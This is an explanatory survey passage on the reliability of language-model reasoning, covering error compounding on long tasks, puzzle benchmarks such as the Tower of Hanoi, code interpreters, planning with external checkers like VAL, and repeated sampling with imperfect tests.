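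By the same formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slow. A gain of less than one percentage point per step barely shows on a short test, but it can make the longest task a model can finish ten times as long.

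### Errors that are not independent

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later step can repair one. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the assumptions as the real question. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gave the counterexample that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

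Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the knowledge and the plan they needed, to test only how well they executed it. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but written reasoning reduced it.

Some steps are also much harder than others. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open models on puzzles without tools, with the best strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every move. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to success on this kind of task, because one move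 that the model reliably gets wrong makes every attempt fail.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured how accuracy falls with length on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying numbers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The formula for independent errors did not fit the results well. Raju and Netrapalli propose instead that there are small errors in the weights a Transformer assigns to earlier tokens at each step. In their explanation, these errors add up over a long text, and the model produces a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold.

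Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which a token can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. To compare the formulas, take a model that completes 100 steps half the time. Independent errors would give it 71% at 50 steps and 25% at 200. The formula of Raju and Netrapalli gives 94% and 16%. Accuracy stays near perfect for longer and then drops more steeply, so a model can look as if it has suddenly stopped reasoning when the same small deviations have been building up all along.

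The formula fitted nearly all the tasks. The clear exception was plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which probably used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt imposed one method, the results fitted the formula again. A good fit doesn't establish the mechanism, because a variant with uncorrelated deviations fitted about as well. More practically, a better prompt can reduce the errors. Raju and Netrapalli told Flash to write numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

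### What a Transformer can compute in principle

Being unable to express a computation is a different problem from executing it unreliably. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however large the problem is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, with realistic numerical precision, one pass can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Most theorists believe this excludes many step-by-step computations.

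Written reasoning loosens the limit because each new token adds another pass through the model, with the earlier text as input. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a suitable Transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Raju and Netrapalli note that with unlimited steps and perfect precision it can do whatever a Turing machine can, which means any computation. Outside memory has a similar effect. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing language model could imitate a universal computer when ordinary software stored and fetched its intermediate results.

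These theorems show that suitable connections exist, but not that training will find them or that the resulting network will run for 32,767 steps without an error. The next move in the Tower of Hanoi takes very little computation, so a model that fails at it while reasoning in writing has not reached a theoretical limit of this kind.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known study of such failures, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They chose puzzles because they can be made harder without changing the rules, and because long versions are less likely than exam questions to appear in the training data. They used the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given order. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone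 else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without written reasoning, as well as o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times without tools, and a simulator checked every move. The models without written reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model on hard ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

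Two further results are harder to explain as chance errors adding up over many moves. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped, even though the models then only had to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, sometimes by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That explanation is close to Marcus's old complaint that networks do well only near their training examples.

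The *p*ⁿ formula accounts for part of the collapse. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the ten-disk version less than once in a thousand attempts, so a sample of 25 attempts would almost certainly contain no correct solutions. But a model with the same accuracy per move would solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle 93% of the time, so something other than length must have caused the failure on that puzzle.

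### The replies to Apple

The most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and made three main objections. Lawsen credits the text mostly to the model Claude Opus.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is partly right. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13, so no model could have written out the longest solutions. Models sometimes stopped early, with a note that the answer would otherwise be too long. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that in the eight-disk puzzle, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Accuracy still collapsed when they had DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most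 likely token, so random token choice was not the main cause.

Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The original study had counted these cases as failures, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them. Their conclusion still held because the models already failed with three pairs, but the error damaged confidence in the study.

For his last objection, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could produce one without understanding the puzzle. Their reply is fair, because a test of whether code helps with reasoning needs a task whose solution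 no model could have memorized.

### A circuit that no model has seen

Koplow and colleagues built such a task from random logic circuits. Each circuit has 12 inputs, each 0 or 1, and a long list of rules. Each rule has three of the inputs and fires when all three are 1. Switches turn individual rules on or off, and the circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of the active rules fire. The model gets the rules found so far and 32 new examples, and has to identify the three inputs of the next rule. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

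The solution is simple but long. For each example, the model has to:

1. work out which of the known, active rules fire;
2. cancel their effect on the output, which reveals whether the new rule fired.

The new rule's inputs are then the three that equal 1 in every example where it fired. The *depth* is the number of known rules. At a depth of 255, about half of them are active in each example, so the model has to make roughly 4,000 rule checks, and a mistake in any one can spoil the result.

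The table shows how often two leading models of 2026 named the rule correctly at a high reasoning setting.

| Depth | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

At depth 255, Sol 5.6's accuracy rose from 1% without code to 88% with it. Four of its six failures with code were server errors, and it was right in 44 of the 46 runs that finished. At depth 15, code added nothing to its accuracy, so a single figure for what code adds would mean very little.

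The test covers only one step at a time, and the model always starts from a correct list of earlier rules, so it does not show whether a model could reconstruct a whole circuit. It also suits code about as well as any task could, because a short program solves it exactly.

In a control experiment with two small Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues tested whether writing the program helps by itself, perhaps by making the model think more clearly. After a model had solved a step with code, they left its working program in the text, switched off the interpreter and gave it the next step. Both models scored below 1%, even with three chances to revise. The program helped them only when a computer ran it, much as the models in Apple's study had gained nothing from reading the algorithm. Running and revising code also mattered more for the smaller model, which often needed several attempts at a program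 that the larger one got right the first time.

### A robot that stacks blocks

In these experiments, the model wrote the code itself. A hybrid system can also have a symbolic planner built in, which is closer to the strong form of Marcus's prescription. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a system with π0, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and directly produces a robot's movements. Each controlled a simulated robot arm that had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with blocks.

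The hybrid system learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves. Software turned these into explicit rules about what each action requires and changes. A conventional planner worked out the order of moves, and small neural networks located the blocks and moved the arm. Duggan and colleagues adapted π0 with 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games.

| | Hybrid | π0 |
|---|---|---|
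| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Success with four blocks, not in training | 78% | 0% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 |

The hybrid used about an eightieth as much energy as π0 in training and about a tenth as much in operation. The training figure for π0 covers only its adaptation to this task, not the much larger amount of energy used to create it. However, π0 is a general model that developers can adapt to many jobs, while Duggan and colleagues trained the hybrid's rules, block detector and movement skills for this one.

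In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus called the study a vindication of Apple's paper and further evidence for hybrids, although he granted that the system was purpose-built. The details support him less than the headline figures do. The three-block game takes seven moves. At π0's success rate of 87% per move, the chance of completing all seven is 0.87⁷, or 38%, close to the 34% it achieved. For the hybrid, 0.99⁷ is 93%, close to its 95%. The hybrid's more reliable movements are therefore enough to explain the three-block result without any difference in planning. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements. When they gave a second version of π0 a perfect plan, one instruction at a time, it never completed the three-block game.

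The four-block result is better evidence of poor generalization. The first block should have gone to the middle, but both versions of π0 tended to take it to the right, as in the three-block game. One version did so even though its instructions specified the correct place.

### Whether the program does the reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues kept tools out of their study on principle. They compared a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on solving integrals by hand, when the teacher already knows the answers and is testing understanding. They also asked how a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code. The circuit experiment gives a fairly clear answer for this kind of task. At depth 255, Opus 4.8 failed all 100 attempts by itself but succeeded in 49 of 50 with code. Current models are far better at working out a procedure than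 at carrying it out.

How much reasoning goes into the program depends on the task. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model may only need to reproduce a textbook example. For the circuit, the computer carried out the repetitive steps, but the model first had to turn an unfamiliar description into a correct procedure. Most people would call that reasoning if a programmer did it.

Code can also replace reasoning that the user wanted to see. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but made the models rely too heavily on the tools' output and reason less deeply. Their reasoning became less coherent as they called tools more often. For example, a program can check a claim about whole numbers for the first million cases, which makes a correct answer likely but doesn't prove the claim for the remaining cases.

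Marcus concluded from Apple's study that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms". This has held up well for executing algorithms, since even the 2026 models in the circuit experiment could not do by themselves what a short program does in under a second. But the models wrote such programs and solved the task by running them.

A code interpreter helps little when nobody can state the task exactly, as with most questions of judgment. It also doesn't catch misunderstandings. When a program crashes, the model can act on the error message, but a program that gets the puzzle's rules wrong may run without errors and return a wrong answer.

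## Planning with a checker outside the model

In planning, software can test the model's answer itself, as long as someone has written down the rules.

A planning problem consists of a start state, a set of permitted actions and a goal. Researchers often use Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that also appeared in Apple's study, in which a hand moves one block at a time. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University gave this example in a talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024):

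- *Start:* The blue block is on the orange block. The orange, red and yellow blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty.
- *Actions:* The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another, put down the block it holds, or stack that block on another. It must be empty before it lifts anything. A block must be clear, with nothing on top, before the hand can lift it or place another block on it.
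- *Goal:* The orange block is on the blue block.

The plan "unstack the blue block from the orange block, pick up the orange block, stack it on the blue block" sounds right. A checker goes through it one action at a time.

| Action | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Blue is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | Allowed; the hand now holds blue |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | Rejected; the hand still holds blue |

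The plan needs one more action, putting blue down on the table. A person would do this without thinking, so the omission is easy to miss in a written plan.

In formal terms, a state *s* is a list of facts, and each action deletes some facts and adds others:

new state = (*s* − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

A plan is valid if each action's conditions are true when the action is taken and the final state contains the goal. VAL, a standard checker for such problems, tests for this. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer to the problem as formally stated. Checking a plan takes a single pass through it, but finding one can require searching a huge number of possible action sequences.

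### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a system that combines a language model with such checkers:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a plan.
2. The model or other software translates the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. The checkers test the plan. Hard checkers test matters of correctness, such as conditions, timing and resources. Soft checkers, which may themselves be language models, judge style and preferences.
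4. If a hard checker rejects the plan, a controller puts the objections into a new prompt. The prompt may name every error, name one, or just tell the model to try again.
5. The model writes another plan. The loop continues until all the hard checkers accept one or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

The system releases only accepted plans. If the hard checkers are sound, it never releases an invalid plan, though it may release no plan at all. People help set up the rules but don't do the repeated prompting. That would take too much of their time, and a person who knows the answer can steer the model toward it without noticing.

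The paper's title contains two claims. The first is that language models cannot plan, or check their own plans, by themselves. The second is that they can help in planning, mainly by suggesting candidates for outside checkers to test. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, since a checker could be useful even for a model that plans well.

Kambhampati and colleagues based their argument that models cannot plan on their own partly on how the models work. A model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so they concluded that it must be recalling something similar to the answer rather than working it out. Written reasoning weakens this argument, just as it loosens the theoretical limit on a single pass. A footnote in their paper anticipates this objection, but replies only that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original task.

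### Blocks under other names

Their experimental evidence was stronger. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 solved 206 with a solved example in the prompt and 210 without one. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in that comparison, solved 356.

The group then disguised the problems to see whether the models were using the rules or remembering familiar block plans. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The conditions and effects stay the same, so the change makes no difference to a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 disguised problems when given an example and 1 when not. In a small trial that Kambhampati described, five people were each offered a $15 bonus for solving one disguised problem, and all of them did.

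When VAL checked GPT-4's plans and returned the errors it found, the success rate rose to 82% on ordinary block problems within 15 rounds, but reached only about 10% on the disguised ones. Rejecting bad plans helps little if the model rarely writes a good one.

### Can a model do the checking?

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether a model is better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them. It used 100 problems of each of four kinds, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. The problems included graph coloring, where connected points must have different colors, and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. The table gives the percentage that GPT-4 solved.

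| | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker only accepts or rejects | Sound checker names the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 |
| Disguised blocks | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 |

Self-checking helped on the ordinary blocks problems but made results worse on all the others. In a separate test of its judgment, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, so the loop often discarded a right answer and ended with a wrong one. GPT-4 also accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans for the blocks problems.

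Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback matters little and most of the gain comes from many guesses and a sound checker. This fits three of the four rows. For ordinary blocks, though, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, so GPT-4 could evidently use specific criticism when it understood the subject.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind later got much better results from self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that is not a reasoning model. They prompted it to check plans as VAL does, by taking each action in turn, looking up its conditions, checking them and writing out the new state. The model reviewed each plan five times, and the majority verdict was used. Its score on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, compared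 with 91.5% when VAL did the checking. On disguised blocks, the score rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with VAL.

Most of the gain came from instructing the model to verify each action. On problems with three to seven blocks, self-checking with a single review raised the score from about 56% to 79.5% with this instruction, but only to 57.5% without it. The earlier failures therefore did not show that a language model cannot check a plan. VAL still did better, raising the score on problems of this size to 92.7%. The most common remaining error in self-checking was accepting an invalid plan, which a sound checker never does.

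### Trips, meetings and calendars

Block problems are artificial, so Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the framework on everyday tasks. In TravelPlanner, the model is given lists of flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, and must produce an itinerary that meets the traveler's requirements, such as a budget. Natural Plan has three parts: planning trips through several cities, arranging meetings with friends around a city, and scheduling appointments that fit several people's calendars. For the city trips, the checkers tested the length of each stay, whether the flights existed, and whether the traveler would be in the right city for each event. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and after up to ten rounds with the checkers.

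| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with checkers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| City trips | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meetings | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendars | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The checkers helped in every case, but three quarters of the TravelPlanner problems remained unsolved. On the hardest city trips, with ten cities, Claude went from 8 to 15 correct out of 200. GPT-4o's big gain on city trips may come partly from better formatting, because the system also reported formatting errors back to the model. Without the checkers, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which scored 6.2%.

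The comparison also favors the framework because the checkers were the benchmarks' own evaluation programs. The model had up to ten attempts, with feedback based on the same rules that decided its score. This setup is realistic for constraints a user can state in advance, such as a budget or a flight schedule. The gain would probably be smaller if the checkers covered only some of the rules.

### Reasoning models without a checker

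In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) called its planning results "a quantum improvement". The group's fuller test, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names.

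o1-preview still did poorly on longer problems and on impossible ones. It scored about 24% on 110 problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory goal, the model recognized only 27 as unsolvable and wrote full plans for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the standard problems in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

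A checker made up for much of this. It raised o1-preview's score on the long block problems to 98.2% within seven rounds, and on TravelPlanner from 10% to 65% within ten. GPT-4o had gained only about 16 points on TravelPlanner, so the stronger model benefited more from the checker. A cheap model with a checker could also do as well as an expensive one without it. On the calendar problems, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% in up to 50 rounds for $2.48, while the reasoning model o1-mini scored 94% by itself for $2.70.

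Later models can solve far larger problems unaided. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds from the International Planning Competition, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and VAL only counted the valid plans. Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a section of the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per task.

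| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the tasks with random names now lowers the best model's score very little. In its written reasoning, the model often identified four of the eight kinds of task despite the disguise, including Blocksworld, so it may have relied on memory for those. But it never identified the other four, and its total on them fell only from 141 to 134. The disguise is still a serious obstacle for a model with little room to reason. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the open model QwQ-32B typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens when it solved disguised block problems. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) capped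 answers at 2,048 tokens, and success fell from 67.5% to 40% as they renamed the symbols.

Very large problems still cause failures. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to collect blocks from many towers and build a new one. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with over 100 blocks to collect, while two conventional planners with a 60-second limit failed at around 25. When an abstract graph replaced the towers, the model failed occasionally from about 90 blocks and consistently beyond 150. The towers were fairly easy to plan for because each held at most one wanted block, so the model could clear them one by one. With two wanted blocks in each tower, it solved about as many problems as before, roughly 58%, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%.

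### What remains of the first thesis

The claim that language models cannot plan is no longer true of the problems that Kambhampati and colleagues used to support it. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, solved 93 of the tasks with random names, with no planning program to help it while it answered. It produces its reasoning one token at a time, like its predecessors, and differs from them in its training and in how much it writes. Its result therefore counts against the claim even if Kambhampati and colleagues meant only ordinary language models, although Valmeekam and colleagues do classify o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model".

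The claim about self-checking is also much weaker now, at least for block problems. But a model working alone still offers no guarantee that its plans are valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL to tell which plans were valid. Conventional planners also still use much less compute and are clearly better at finding provably shortest plans.

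How much a formal tool adds now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared models alone with a pipeline built on PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, on four sets of tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld. With the pipeline, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three sets and above 90% on the fourth, but it did much worse alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline.

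### Who writes the checker

VAL can check any plan whose rules someone has written in PDDL. Nobody has such a list of rules for a wedding or a company reorganization, and a checker can enforce only the rules it is given.

A plan can also satisfy every rule and still be poor. In another of Kambhampati's block examples, the orange block has to go on the red one, which is sitting on blue. The plan on the slide is valid, but it uses two of its six actions to move red to the table first, which is unnecessary. A checker could also accept a poor plan for the meeting problems in Natural Plan, where the goal is to see as many friends as possible. Apart from the format check, the only checker that Gundawar and colleagues describe tests whether each meeting is feasible, so it would accept a day with a single meeting. Soft checkers are meant to judge the quality of a plan, but Kambhampati and colleagues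 claim no guarantee for the ones that rely on language models.

They argue that models can help to build missing checkers. A model can draft the list of actions, conditions and effects for a new subject, and an expert can correct the draft once and reuse it for every later problem. With light human supervision, a model also listed the kinds of checker needed for TravelPlanner. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the checking programs for their tasks. After small repairs to syntax and function calls, these programs worked as well as the benchmarks' own checkers.

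This makes the framework much more practical, but the benchmarks already had correct checkers to compare the new ones with. In a new field, the expert has to notice when the model's draft leaves out a rule. If nobody does, the checkers will approve plans that break that rule, and the system will release them.

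## Drawing many attempts and keeping those that pass a test

On most of the planning and puzzle tests that Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4, an outside checker helped mainly by letting the model try again. Developers can take this much further with *repeated sampling*, which means running a model hundreds or thousands of times on one problem and keeping an answer that passes a test. The attempts differ because software picks each token partly at random.

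### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose that each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts are then wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.05 of being right, a hundred attempts include a right answer about 99% of the time. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors applies the same arithmetic to a long calculation in which every step has to be right, whereas here one success is enough. An even chance of getting at least one right answer takes roughly 0.7/*p* attempts, which is 14 at a success rate of 5% and about 690,000 at one in a million.

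A right answer among many attempts is useful only if something can identify it. A list of all 10,000 possible codes for a four-digit lock helps only someone who can try them on the lock, which opens for the right one. If there is no test and the user picks one of the hundred attempts at random, it is still right only 5% of the time.

The formula also holds only for one problem at a time. If a model's average success rate is 5% because it solves half the problems 10% of the time and the other half never, a hundred attempts at each problem will solve about half of them, not the 99% the formula gives. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was right in 27% of its attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. They actually solved 61%, because the model almost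 never solved 44 of the problems.

### Tasks with and without a test

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of repeated sampling. It measures *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. One of its benchmarks is SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. The model has to edit the code, and a repair counts as correct if it passes the project's unit tests, which are short programs that compare the code's output with the expected result.

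DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of these problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt each. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

The 56% partly reflects the setup, because the same tests selected the repairs and graded them. A programmer with a new bug often has no test for it yet. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests also gave inconsistent results when Brown and colleagues ran them repeatedly on the same code.

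The mathematics problems had no such test. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the attempts, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried to select the right answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. The largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Both methods failed to select a right answer for most problems. A majority vote can't select the right answer when it is rare.

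Better selection methods have appeared since. Iyengar compares several on answers from a larger Llama model. Selecting answers by a score that combines many imperfect checkers gave a correct answer for 86% to 93% of the problems in one mathematics test, compared with about 81% when language models acted as judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the combined score gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to one judge did.

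Adding judges doesn't reliably help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict barely changed the success rate in mathematics, though it raised the rate on GPQA by up to 4.8 percentage points.

### A test that sometimes accepts wrong answers

Unit tests are much better than a vote, but they can miss bugs. Take 10,000 attempts at a problem with *p* at 0.05, and a checker that accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. It accepts all 500 right answers, and 190 of the 9,500 wrong ones. Of the 690 accepted answers, 500 are right, or about 72%. In general, if *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts,

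share of accepted answers that are right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula because doubling it doubles both the right and the wrong answers. On a harder problem, with *p* at 0.01, the same checker accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so only 34% of the accepted answers are right.

Iyengar derives how quickly a system reaches this ceiling if it submits one accepted answer at random. Each attempt passes with probability *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and after *k* attempts

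chance of submitting a right answer = (*p*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ)

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that anything has passed at all. For the two problems above, this gives:

| Attempts | *p* = 0.05, perfect checker | *p* = 0.05, faulty checker | *p* = 0.01, perfect checker | *p* = 0.01, faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 10% | 9% |
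| 100 | 99% | 72% | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 34% |

The faulty checker's errors barely reduce success with ten attempts, but they are the only thing limiting it with a thousand. A proof checker doesn't impose this limit because it never accepts a wrong proof.

Rejecting a right answer is usually less harmful than accepting a wrong one, because further attempts can make up for it. If only one attempt is made, the right answer is lost. In Iyengar's data on a software agent, 32.5% of single attempts were right, but only 25.1% were both right and accepted by the language model that checked them.

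### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has a small set of original tests and a much larger extended set. They used the original tests to select programs and the extended tests to check whether the selected programs worked. In one task, a function had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

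Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several weak models, a program that passed was less likely to be right than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. These models can't match GPT-4o on these tasks, however many attempts they make.

Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the damage hidden bugs can do, scoring a right program +1, a wrong one that passed −4, and no passing program 0. For all four models in this experiment, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even with free computation. If bugs do enough damage, it is best not to use the model at all.

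This is consistent with the formula, in which more attempts leave the share of right answers unchanged, because the formula describes one problem and a test contains many. The model solves the easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern when people rechecked accepted answers, with a larger share of false answers on problems that had needed more attempts. When fewer attempts pass, the checker's errors make up more of the passing answers. If a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and one attempt in ten passes, about 18% of the passing answers are wrong. If one in 25 passes, about half are wrong. If one in 50 passes, all of them can be wrong.

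Iyengar reports that on HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. This can be consistent with the seemingly opposite finding by Stroebl and colleagues, because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If the two models succeeded 5% and 90% of the time, for example, about 22% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. A developer who switches to a better model still has to measure *f* again, because it depends on both the model and the tests.

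### Searching for programs with a score

In all these experiments, each attempt started from nothing. A system can learn more from its attempts if the test returns a score instead of a verdict, because it can then build on the best ones. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), introduced such a system, FunSearch, at Google DeepMind. It works in a loop:

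1. A person writes a simple starting program and a scoring function.
2. Software takes two earlier programs from a database, favoring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model writes a new version.
4. Software runs the new program and computes its score.
5. If the program works, it goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch doesn't change the network during the search. To keep the programs varied, it runs several separate populations and periodically replaces the worst populations with copies of programs from the better ones.

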